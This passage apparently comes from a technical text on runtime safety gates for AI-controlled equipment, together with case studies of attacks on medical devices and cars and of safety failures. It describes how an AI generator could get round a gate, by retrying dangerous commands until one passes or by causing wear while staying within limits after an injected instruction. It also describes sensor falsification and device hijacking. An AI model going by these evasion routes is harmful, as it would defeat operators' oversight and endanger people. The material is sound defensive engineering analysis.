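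Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the condition keeps the state inside the safe region. If noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside, the same controllers tend to bring it back. The theorem requires that in every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. If the inlet valve jams open, there may be no such command, leaving the filter without a safe command to send.

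This form of the condition also assumes that the filter receives an exact level measurement and that the valve responds immediately. For a real tank, engineers need to allow for measurement error and delay.

### The tank in numbers

Suppose the level must never pass 95%. The tank fills by at most 0.5 points a second, and the valve takes 6 seconds to close. The gate reads the level every 2 seconds, and the sensor may be wrong by 1 point in either direction. The level at which the gate must act is then

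95 − 1 − 0.5 × (2 + 6) = 90%.

The worst case runs as follows:

1. The sensor reads just under 90% while the true level is just under 91%, so the gate leaves the valve open.
2. Two seconds later the true level is just under 92%. The gate takes its next reading, which is now above 90%, and orders the valve to close.
3. The valve takes 6 seconds to close. Even if liquid enters at full speed throughout, the level rises by only 3 more points and stops just under 95%.

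This calculation does not use the AI's commands, so the limit holds even if the AI requests a level of 100% or commands an open valve every second.

The tank's interlock shuts the valve at a reading of 95%, but by the same arithmetic the level could still rise to just under 100% in the worst case. The interlock therefore prevents an overflow only narrowly, and it cannot hold the tank to 95%.

The gate leaves the top 5 points of the tank unused, and it may act at a true level of 89% when the sensor reads high. The managers let the AI choose set points up to 90%, but a set point that high would trip the gate repeatedly. They could stop this chattering by lowering the AI's maximum set point and keeping the fallback in control until the level has dropped well below 90%.

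The guarantee needs all of the following to be true:

- The sensor reading is within 1 point of the true level.
- Nothing raises the level faster than 0.5 points a second, including foam and liquid from other pipes.
- The valve closes fully within 6 seconds every time, even if the power fails.
- The gate never misses a reading and adds no delay of its own.
- The AI has no other path to the valve and cannot change the gate's program or threshold.
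- Shutting the inlet is safe for as long as the fallback is in charge.

These facts can change even when the AI doesn't. If the plant installs a larger pump that fills the tank at 0.75 percentage points a second, somebody has to remember to recalculate the level at which the gate must act, which is now 88%. If the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, shutting the inlet would be the wrong fallback, and engineers would need a different safe action and a new calculation.

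### Learned controllers behind a gate

A gate with a guarantee of this kind should let a plant replace its AI model without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when it does. They call whatever proposes the commands a generator, which may be a learned controller or a language model. Their bound on the probability of breaking a safety rule over a period is

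ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

Each ᾱ is an upper limit on the chance that, at one decision, the gate's list of permitted commands contains a command it cannot certify as safe. T is the number of decisions, and η is the remaining chance that the engineers' safety analysis of the equipment and its fallback does not hold. The sum does not depend on the generator, so it stays the same even if an adversary replaces the generator midway. The result holds only if the generator cannot bypass the gate.

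The sum can still grow large. A gate that decides every 2 seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day, so an error chance of one in a million per decision gives a bound of about 4% a day, before adding η. The true risk may be much lower, but we cannot show this from the formula.

Wan and colleagues also found a flaw in gates that test each command separately, a common design. The more dangerous commands the AI proposes, the more likely it is that at least one will pass. If a gate has a 5% chance of passing a dangerous command and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of ten different dangerous commands is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty commands it is 92%. The AI need not be malicious, since planning programs routinely try again after a refusal.

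To solve this, the gate can first compute the full set of commands it considers safe, and limit the probability that the set contains any dangerous command. The AI can then choose from the set any number of times. The tank's gate already works this way, because it permits only a closed valve when the reading is 90% or more. Its rule is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is in the reading.

Engineers must also describe the safe operating region accurately. If they draw it too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily and the learned controller's better performance is lost. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by using a design-stage analysis to construct a region suited to current conditions while the system runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes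 a related technique, real-time reachability, which calculates, within the computing time available, which states the equipment could reach next.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the learned and safety components cooperate in interpreting sensor data. In earlier work in this line, the safe controller passed limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks. Sending information to the AI cannot corrupt the fallback, but anything the fallback accepts from the AI crosses a trust boundary and needs checking.

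The switching rule also has to suit the equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the design to deep-learning controllers in two use cases and finds that each needs its own rule. *GURU* (2026) extends the design to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations, in which a rules engine decides when validated solvers and algorithms take over. Researchers have begun to test gates on commands proposed by language models.

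Evidence from equipment in use is more limited than the theory. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reviews flight tests of controllers trained by trial and error. In one set of trials, the learned controller met an accuracy criterion of 1° per axis in all seven attempts, while the conventional onboard controller met it in three of seven. An experiment on the European satellite OPS-SAT tested onboard software and some commands, but no learned controller steered the satellite using live feedback. The review recommends that researchers state how much authority they gave the controller and whether operators or safety systems could intervene. Without those details, readers can infer little from a successful flight about how the controller would behave unsupervised.

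### When the readings are false

False data injection defeats this gate too. If the sensor reports 50% in a tank that is 96% full, the gate calculates a margin of 45 points and lets the AI open the valve. A barrier filter would do the same because it calculates h from the same reading. A false glucose reading creates the equivalent danger in an insulin pump, and researchers have produced such readings in the laboratory.

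Better software cannot solve this if the false reading is the only evidence. Wan and colleagues prove that for two states that require different decisions,

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the allowed risk of permitting something unsafe, β is the allowed chance of failing to permit something useful, and δ measures how far the evidence differs between the two states, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If a full tank produces the same readings as a half-full one, δ is 0. A gate that opens the valve 99% of the time when the tank is half full then has at least a 99% risk of opening it when the tank is full. Reducing that risk without opening the valve less often at half full requires a measurement the attacker has not falsified.

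Many systems check measurements against one another, and ASTM's standard requires this. A flow meter on the tank's inlet, for example, could expose a false level reading. If the meter shows liquid entering at full speed while the reported level stays at 50% and nothing flows out, one of the instruments is wrong.

Electricity grids make this comparison on a large scale. Control centres collect readings from many meters and calculate the state of the grid that fits them best, a process called state estimation. In the simplified linear model, z is the list of readings, x̂ is the estimated state, and the matrix H gives the readings that each state should produce. The software raises an alarm if

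‖z − Hx̂‖ > τ,

where the left side, the residual, measures the total disagreement between the actual and expected readings, and τ is the amount of disagreement the operators tolerate.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this test can miss deliberate falsification. A faulty meter usually disagrees with its neighbours, but an attacker who knows the grid's layout and controls enough meters can make the readings fit a different but possible state of the grid. The residual then does not grow, however large the error in the estimate. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity.

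The result does not mean that ten meters could black out a real grid. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that an attacker would need the grid's current layout, which changes often and which power companies guard closely. Many meters are in protected substations. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something odd in the results. But the test still has a weakness, because a consistency check can establish only that the readings fit together. At the tank, an attacker who falsified both the level sensor and the flow meter could make their readings agree too.

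### Why fewer than half the sensors

More sensors help only if the attacker cannot control too many of them. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that an algorithm can recover the true state of a linear system only if the attacker controls fewer than half the sensors. In a linear system, the next state and the sensor readings are fixed weighted sums of the current state's variables. The paper sets no limit on how false the attacked readings may be.

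If two of a tank's four level sensors report 50% and the other two report 96%, the tank may be half full with the high readings falsified, or nearly full with the low readings falsified. Both explanations involve the same number of attacked sensors, so no calculation can determine which is true.

The exact condition for correcting q attacked sensors is that any two different starting states produce different readings on more than 2q sensors over the whole observation period, since readings over time give more information about the system. If the states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker can falsify half of those and make the two states look alike. For almost all linear systems with p sensors, an algorithm can correct for up to p/2 − 1 attacked sensors, rounded up, which is one out of three, one out of four and two out of five.

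The tank could use three level sensors, each accurate to within 1 point unless someone attacks it. Suppose the true level is 96%, and the gate uses either the middle reading or the highest:

| Sensors attacked | Readings (%) | Middle reading (%) | Highest reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5, 96, 96.5 | 96 | 96.5 |
| One | 50, 96, 96.5 | 96 | 96.5 |
| Two | 50, 50, 96.5 | 50 | 96.5 |
| Three | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |

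If one sensor is attacked, the middle reading still falls within the range of the two unattacked sensors' readings, so it is within 1 point of the true value and the 90% threshold still works. If two sensors are attacked, the middle reading is false and the gate lets the tank overflow.

Using the highest sensor reading keeps the inlet valve shut when the tank is full, as long as one sensor remains uncompromised. However, an attacker who controls just one sensor can make it report 99% and stop the tank from filling at all. That may be acceptable for a mixing tank, where a shut inlet is safe. An insulin pump has no equivalent safe setting, because both too little and too much insulin harm the patient.

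Keeping a system safe can require less information than recovering the system's exact state. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which a controller can guarantee safety against every possible attack on a limited number of sensors. In a drone test reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), the filter kept the aircraft out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

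The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues assumes that engineers know how the system behaves, that the unattacked sensors give exact readings and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Finding the smallest set of attacked sensors that explains the data can take too much computing to be practical. They offer a faster method, but it corrects for the maximum possible number of attacks only in some systems.

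The count also depends on what the sensors share. Fawzi and colleagues treat an attack on a sensor's communication link like an attack on the sensor itself. If the tank's three sensors send their readings through one device, an attacker who controls that device controls all three. Three identical sensors with the same software flaw may not be much better.

### Independent layers and safety integrity levels

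Engineers use two international standards to decide how reliable a safety instrumented system must be, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Each safety function, such as closing a separate shut-off valve when the tank is too full, gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. These levels concern reliability and are unrelated to Biba's integrity levels for data.

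For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the levels correspond to these average probabilities of failing when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that operate more often or continuously, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead. The probabilities describe random hardware failures. Design mistakes and software errors do not occur at a steady random rate, so the standards address them mainly by setting requirements for how engineers develop and test the system.

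Engineers often choose the SIL using layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply by the probability that each protective layer fails, and compare the result with a target. If the result exceeds the target, they add a safety function with a SIL high enough to meet it. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that the calculation assumes the layers are independent, and that cyberattacks undermine this assumption for the control and safety systems.

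Suppose that once in 10 years, the tank's ordinary controls fail in a way that would cause an overflow. A SIL 2 safety function fails one in every 200 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. The interlock does not count as another layer, because it runs in the same PLC as the ordinary controls and one fault could disable both.

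Now suppose that once in 100 years an intruder reaches an engineering computer that can change both the PLC and the safety controller, and uses it to disable the protection and overfill the tank. That alone causes 0.01 overflows a year, 20 times the calculated rate. The general rule for two failures A and B is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Multiplying the separate failure rates is correct only if one layer's failure does not change the other's chance of failing. When one intruder can reach both layers, the second probability may rise from 1 in 200 to nearly 1. Improving the safety function's hardware to SIL 3 would hardly help, because the intruder does not need a random breakdown. The once-in-100-years figure is also much less certain than a hardware failure rate, since it depends on who wants to attack the plant. In the Triton intrusion, attackers reached a real plant's safety controllers.

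A Simplex arrangement doesn't by itself make its two controllers independent. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that engineers still have to examine the sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and communications that the controllers share. A fallback controller that shares the AI's computer and administrator password adds little protection against an intruder who has that password.

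According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear rules require a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated from each other as possible. Copies of the same software can share a fault even when they run on separate computers. *GURU* describes this as the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls, and diverse designs as the established defence. Diversity also helps against attackers, because a flaw in one product may be absent from another, but it leaves the plant with more products to maintain and update.

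### Harm inside the permitted limits

An AI can keep the tank below 95% at all times and still do damage. Suppose an injected instruction leads it to move the level set point between 40% and 80% every five minutes. Every level in that range is safe, so the gate never acts. But 288 set point changes a day wear out the valve much sooner than its makers intended. The AI could also waste energy, strain the heater or spoil each batch slightly by moving the temperature set point up and down within its range. Operators may blame these problems on ageing equipment.

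The guarantee that Wan and colleagues prove is compatible with all of this, because the generator still determines how well the system does its job. A hostile generator could also propose only unsafe commands, which would keep the fallback in charge indefinitely. The tank would never overflow, but it would also produce nothing, which in a water works could mean cutting off the supply.

Engineers can handle some of these harms with the same mathematics by adding them to the state description. If n is the number of valve movements so far today and B is the daily allowance, then B − n is another margin that the gate can keep from falling below zero. Engineers can set similar allowances for energy use and limit how fast a set point may change. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cars. It considers immediate dangers such as collisions,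 and also whether a command leaves the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

Each allowance has to leave room for ordinary work. If the tank normally needs 100 valve movements a day, the managers might allow 150 for busy days. An attacker who stays just below 150 every day would then wear the valve out about a third sooner than planned. To notice this, someone has to compare the valve's use over several weeks with what production required, using records from a source the AI cannot alter.

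The foaming mixture from the earlier example needs a limit that changes with the recipe. When an operator is about to add the foaming ingredient, the safe level might be 70% instead of 95%, and the gate's threshold would fall to 65% under the same assumptions about delay and error. The gate therefore needs the current recipe step as an input. If that input comes from the AI's summary, an attacker who controls the AI can choose which limit applies.

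## Laboratory attacks on pacemakers, insulin pumps and cars

The gate on the mixing tank protects it only while the level sensor is accurate and the AI has no other path to the valve. Since 2008, security researchers have tested similar assumptions on heart implants, insulin pumps and cars sold to the public. They repeatedly found ways to reach the parts that could cause harm, in cars often through a component unrelated to driving.

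### Heart implants and insulin pumps

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if its rhythm becomes dangerous. Clinicians adjust it by radio, using a machine called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues found that a commercial model also accepted commands from their own radio equipment. According to Denning, Kohno and Fu in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (2008), Halperin's team could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off treatment and induce fibrillation, the chaotic rhythm the device is meant to stop.

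Clinicians sometimes deliberately induce fibrillation, with a team standing by, to check that the defibrillator ends it. The command to induce fibrillation was therefore legitimate, and the device's only failure was that it did not verify who sent it. The researchers carried out the attack from a few centimetres away, on a device that was not implanted in a patient.

Demonstrations on insulin pumps followed in 2011. Jerome Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, changed the settings of his own pump by radio. Barnaby Jack, then at the security company McAfee, showed an audience that he could make a pump empty its reservoir of insulin. In *Hijacking an Insulin Pump*, published the same year, Li, Raghunathan and Jha described listening in on a pump's radio link and taking control of the pump.

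Anandhakrishnan and Hussain (2024) report in *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* that Medtronic recalled the remote controllers for some of its pumps in 2018 because strangers might have used the link to control insulin delivery. From 2013, people with diabetes and their families had used the same weakness, the open radio links of older pumps, to build automated insulin delivery systems, about three years before the first commercial one. Securing a pump's radio link against strangers can also stop its owner from building such a system.

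### A false glucose reading

The 2011 demonstrations sent commands straight to the pump. In an automated system, an attacker can also change the dose by falsifying the glucose readings. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, built a platform to test this with a commercial sensor, an open-source insulin controller and a simulated patient. Once a minute, it goes through these steps:

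1. The simulator calculates the patient's glucose level.
2. Two pumps mix a liquid with that much glucose in it and push it past the sensor.
3. The sensor's reading travels through a smartphone to the controller.
4. The controller chooses an insulin dose, and the simulator works out the patient's response.

In the attack, a phone app overwrote the sensor's stored readings with higher ones. In response, the controller recommended more insulin than in the ordinary runs, with a spike about 100 minutes in, although the simulated patient did not need the extra insulin. Bird and colleagues plot the increase but do not quantify it. They report that the sensor's readings differed from the true level by an average of 3.6% in three ordinary runs and 18.8% in three runs under attack.

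Bird and colleagues cite 20% as a criterion for acceptable clinical performance, so the sensor would have met it even during the attack. An average over several hours can hide a large error that lasts only one hour. Sensors of this kind typically shut down when their readings change implausibly fast, but this one kept running even though the attack occasionally lapsed and the reading dropped back to the true value.

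The false values also came from the genuine sensor. A controller that only verified which sensor it was connected to would have accepted them.

The insulin and the patient were both simulated, so the experiment does not show whether a real pump's alarms, or the patient's own suspicion, would have prevented harm. Wrong readings can injure people, however. Bird and colleagues describe a recent recall of sensors from one production line that, because of a fault rather than an attack, reported falsely low glucose levels. This left patients with high blood sugar for days, and the reports included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

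### From the car radio to the brakes

In a modern car, separate small computers control the brakes, engine, doors and radio, and exchange messages over shared internal networks. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues connected their own equipment to such a network. They could stop the engine, and they could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics objected that anyone who can get inside a car to plug something in can also cut the brake lines.

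In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues answered the critics in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* by taking over a mass-produced sedan without touching it. They got in through mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the media player, the hands-free phone connection and the built-in cellular link. In one test, a single command over the internet made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime at the same time. In another, a remote attacker unlocked and started a car so an accomplice could drive it.

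An attacker could reach the brakes through the media player because any computer on the car's network can send messages to all the others, and the messages do not prove who sent them. The brake computer acts on any correctly formed command, whether it came from the stability control or the media player. Designers had put the media player on the network for useful features, such as raising the volume at higher speeds and sounding warning chimes.

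The radio also receives songs, phone calls and broadcasts from outside the car. A flaw in how it processes any of these can let an attacker run code on it and send any message the radio can send. Under Biba's rules, a radio that had played an untrusted file would drop to low integrity and could no longer command the brakes, but the car's network had no such rule. A language-model agent that reads emails and can also write to a PLC poses much the same risk.

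Nearly all the flaws that Checkoway and colleagues found lay where one company's code met another's. Carmakers bought finished components from suppliers, often without seeing the source code, and wrote the connecting code themselves. They did not always know what a component could do. In one case, the carmaker apparently didn't realise that its media player could still install new software from a disc.

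Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, reported a similar takeover of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that worked from anywhere in the United States. The Jeep's radio was connected to both of the car's internal networks. After taking over the radio, they needed a further stage to send messages to the rest of the car, but then nothing in the network layout separated them from the steering and brakes. They demonstrated the attack during a journalist's test drive. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

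When Checkoway and colleagues did their work, steering was one of the last parts of a car without computer control. The Jeep had automatic parking and lane keeping, which both need software that can turn the wheel. Engineers added these features for convenience and safety, but the features also gave the car's network control authority over the steering, which anyone who broke into the network could then use.

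### Gateways and interlocks between vehicle networks

Checkoway and colleagues did not think carmakers could solve the problem by isolating the radio completely, because too many useful features depend on its connections. A gateway, a device that passes only the messages on a fixed list between two networks, could send the car's speed to the radio for volume control and block every message from the radio to the brakes.

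The gateway itself also needs protection. Koscher and colleagues found a unit connected to both of their test car's networks that accepted new software from the less trusted one, so an attacker could reprogram it as a bridge between them. Checkoway and colleagues recommend that a component on several networks accept new software only from the network least exposed to the outside.

After the Jeep demonstration, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, looked at radios in other makers' cars. CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio* reported that NHTSA found Audi and Bentley had installed units with several layers of security and separate communication domains. Their units also interacted differently with the rest of the car.

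A gateway has to let some messages through. If a driver can park the car from a phone, for instance, steering commands have to travel from outside the car to the steering. The gateway can check that a command is on its list of allowed commands, but it would pass a parking command whether it came from the owner or a stranger. An interlock in the steering can limit the damage, for example by refusing parking commands when the car is moving faster than walking pace.

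The Jeep had interlocks of this sort. Above about 5 to 10 miles per hour, most of its computers ignored diagnostic commands, which are meant for mechanics, so Valasek and Miller could disable the brakes or take over the steering only at low speed. If the brake computer received conflicting messages about whether to brake for a collision, it turned off collision prevention. The brakes in an older Toyota Prius instead followed whichever message arrived more often.

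Both protections have weaknesses. The speed limit works only if the speed reading is correct, and an attacker who creates conflicting messages can leave the driver without collision prevention. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, concluded that the safety systems in these vehicles mitigated but did not completely prevent this kind of attack.

### Emergency access to an implant

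An ambulance crew may find an unconscious man whose implanted defibrillator is giving him shocks he does not need. The crew has never met him, and his hospital may be in another country, but they must be able to take control of the implant within minutes. The implant must also refuse an attacker who has the same equipment. The tank's gate could safely shut the inlet in any case of doubt, but an implant has no such safe default, because the patient may die if it refuses the crew or accepts the attacker.

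The implant's radio receives the same signal from both of them. Wan and colleagues' theorem implies that no rule can separate the two on identical evidence, so any solution has to give the implant additional evidence.

One way to protect an implant is to require a secret key for access. If the programming devices in every hospital share the same key, a thief who steals one device could access every implant. If each implant has its own key, an emergency crew has to get it from a database that works everywhere at any hour, or from something the patient carries, such as a bracelet. Denning, Borning and colleagues interviewed 13 people with heart implants about such ideas for *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), and some disliked wearing a visible sign of their condition.

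*They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues, 2011) proposed a shield, a radio device that the patient wears near the implant. The shield jams any command that does not come through it. It also covers the implant's transmissions with noise, which it can subtract because it generated the noise. The patient's regular clinicians communicate with the shield over an encrypted link, and it relays their commands to the implant. In an emergency, staff remove the shield, and the implant accepts commands from any programming device.

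The shield's main advantage is that it works with implants already in patients, so they don't need surgery to replace them. In tests with commercial implants inside bacon and ground beef, it blocked commands from ordinary equipment even at close range. An attacker with 100 times the shield's power could still get through from a few metres away, though the shield could detect this and sound an alarm. Denning and colleagues had proposed a similar wearable device, the cloaker, in 2008, but it works only with implants designed for it.

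Both designs depend on the patient wearing and charging another device. They also reverse Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default, since a missing shield or a flat battery opens the implant to everyone. Jamming might also disturb another patient's equipment nearby.

*Heart-to-Heart* (Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar, 2013) uses touch as evidence that a clinician may access an implant. The clinician holds a sensor against the patient's skin while the implant measures the same heartbeats from inside. The time between beats varies slightly and unpredictably, so only someone touching the patient at that moment should have a matching list of intervals. Each side commits to its list before seeing the other's, so an attacker can't copy the implant's list.

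Suppose each interval gives four unpredictable bits, or 16 equally likely values. A stranger who guesses ten intervals has a 1 in 16¹⁰ chance of getting them all right, about one in a trillion. But two sensors never agree perfectly, so the implant has to tolerate some mismatches. If it accepts a list with up to two wrong intervals, the chance rises to

(1 + 10 × 15 + 45 × 15²) / 16¹⁰,

or about one in 107 million. That is still small, but each further mismatch the designers allow for the sake of the ambulance crew also helps the stranger.

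The calculation depends on the heartbeat being unpredictable. A pacemaker that paces every beat at a fixed rate removes much of the variation, and a stopped heart gives no intervals. Cameras can also estimate a pulse from small changes in skin colour, so the method is secure only as long as cameras remain less precise than a sensor on the skin.

Halperin and colleagues suggested alerting the patient with a sound or vibration whenever someone communicates with the implant. Their prototype drew its power from the incoming radio signal, so an attacker could not use it to drain the implant's battery. They also proposed sending a key as a vibration that the patient can feel and a clinician can pick up by touch. An alert alone never locks out a clinician, but it doesn't stop an attacker, and the patient might sleep through it or not know what to do.

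| Proposal | Clinician with an unconscious patient | Stranger across the street | Stranger next to the patient on a crowded train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on a bracelet | Gets in if the patient is wearing it | Stays out | Gets in after reading the bracelet |
| Shield | Gets in by removing the shield | Stays out while the shield is on and working | Gets in by taking the shield |
| Matching heartbeats | Gets in if the beats vary enough | Stays out | May get in by touching the patient's skin |
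| Alert only | Gets in | Gets in, but the patient may notice | Gets in, but the patient may notice |

Requiring touch seems the best of these defenses against remote attackers, who can threaten many patients at once. Someone close enough to touch a patient can usually hurt them in simpler ways. Heartbeat matching needs a backup because it may fail in the worst emergencies. Either method could be combined with an alert.

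Designers can also limit what emergency access permits. Hospitals already do this crudely with magnets. A magnet held over most implanted defibrillators suspends their shocks, and one held over most pacemakers makes them pace at a fixed rate. In most models, the effect ends when the clinician removes the magnet. An ambulance crew may need to suspend shocks but has no need to induce fibrillation, so the implant could reserve the command to induce it for clinicians with a key. Suspending shocks still carries some risk, since it could kill a patient who is about to need one.

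### Checks on commands and limits in the pump

These experiments show why a device should check each command as well as the connection it arrives on. In the attack on the glucose sensor, the link to the controller worked normally, but nothing checked who could overwrite a reading. Checkoway and colleagues recommend that an incoming call only wake the car, which would then dial out to collect any requests. They also found that their Bluetooth attack would have been much harder if the car had accepted new phones only after the driver put it in pairing mode.

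An attacker can copy even an authenticated command and send it again later. The device can reject the copy if each command includes a number that it accepts only once. An implant runs on a small battery, which an attacker could drain by repeatedly sending false requests, so checking each request should use very little power.

The last protection is a limit built into the part that does the physical work. After a simulated meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate, the controller that Bird and colleagues used gave about 6 units of insulin. Suppose the pump cannot deliver more than 8 units in two hours, whatever the controller commands. That limit would allow the meal dose and stop a command to empty the reservoir. However, it would also allow 6 units when the same patient has an empty stomach, which could be dangerous, because the pump cannot detect whether the patient has eaten.

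Engineers can set a better limit on a steering motor by capping its force at a level the driver can easily overcome. A false command to turn then produces only a tug on the wheel, and the driver acts as the fallback controller as long as they are holding it.

### Repair after sale

Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, knew about the car's security flaw before the public did. According to FCA US's *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015), outside testers found it in January 2014, and the radio's supplier immediately began work on improvements. Valasek and Miller reported their first findings to the company that October. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in July 2015, 18 months after the testers found the flaw.

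NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) describes two repairs, one much faster than the other. The mobile carrier closed the opening on its own network, which immediately stopped long-distance attacks without anyone touching a car. The slower repair removed the flaw itself, and owners had to install an update from a USB drive, which they received by post or prepared themselves, or take the car to a dealer.

By October 2015, 38% of the vehicles had the repair. The share rose to 80% a year after the recall (FCA US, *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*, 2016) and 98.6% after two years, leaving about 19,000 vehicles unrepaired (FCA US, *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*, 2017). When NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2016, it stated that the remedies appeared to have eliminated the remote vulnerabilities (*ODI Resume*, 2016).

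Over-the-air updates would reach cars faster, but they also give attackers another way in. The disc function that the carmaker had overlooked was also a way to install updates. Devices have to verify that each update comes from their maker, and someone has to keep a list of every component that can accept one. Implants are harder to update than cars because a failed update may require surgery.

### How often attacks happen

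These experiments don't measure how often criminals attack such devices, because the researchers chose their targets for other reasons. Valasek and Miller studied the layouts of many vehicles and picked the Jeep because it seemed to present fewer obstacles than most and fitted their budget. Their paper took three years of work. Checkoway and colleagues studied one car model and knew of no attacks outside research.

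At the time, FCA US had seen no attacks outside research, and NHTSA's file listed only the demonstration when it opened, with no complaints, crashes or injuries. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Medical Devices*, the defibrillator researchers considered the risk to patients low and urged them not to refuse the device. They knew of no implant patient harmed by a malicious attack.

A long period without incidents is less reassuring about attacks than about hardware failures, because the same software flaw can be present in hundreds of thousands of cars at once, as in the Jeep's case, and cause no harm until someone exploits it.

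Investigators may also fail to recognise an attack. If a patient collapsed after an attack like the one Bird and colleagues staged, the controller's records would show a high glucose reading followed by the right insulin dose for that reading. The true reading would be missing because the attack had overwritten it in the sensor.

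## Investigations of accidents and intrusions

Investigators of a real accident or intrusion have to reconstruct what happened, sometimes without records that the event destroyed, whereas laboratory researchers know exactly what they did to a device. But investigators see equipment in ordinary use, with its owners' actual passwords, alarms and habits. The first two cases below involved no attacker. In both, designers had given a component more control authority than anything independent of it could check.

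### Software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times as strong, with a target and a filter in its path to convert and weaken it. A turntable held these parts and the equipment for electron treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

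The Therac-20, an earlier model of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, although clinics had installed only 11 of the machines. The Therac-20's software had related faults, but nobody had noticed them because the interlocks had prevented any injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident records rarely allow such a close comparison of similar faults with and without interlocks.

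The Therac-25 also displayed false information to its operators. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard procedure, and the machine stopped again. After the fifth stop it required a full reset. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical single treatment is about 200. Leveson and Turner explain that the beam was so strong that it overwhelmed the instruments measuring the dose, which then indicated a low one. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that stoppages were common and that she had been taught an overdose was virtually impossible.

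AECL suspected one of the switches that reported the turntable's position, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the switch system and the software, then claimed that the hazard had fallen by at least five orders of magnitude. The company had been just as confident in 1983, when its safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but left out software errors.

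In September 1985, a consultant working for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one that November. AECL did not fit one at the time, and four more overdoses followed the consultant's report. In 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. That circuit resembles the fallback in Sha's Simplex design because it works without anyone having to identify the fault in the main controller that caused the pulse.

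Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Three decades later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A plant that moves its tank's 95% rule from the PLC into an AI's instructions would repeat AECL's decision with a less predictable program.

### One sensor and a more powerful function

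Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. During development, the company expanded the function's authority so that it could move the aircraft's tail surface further than first planned. MCAS still acted on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes this as contrary to long-standing engineering principles and a federal requirement.

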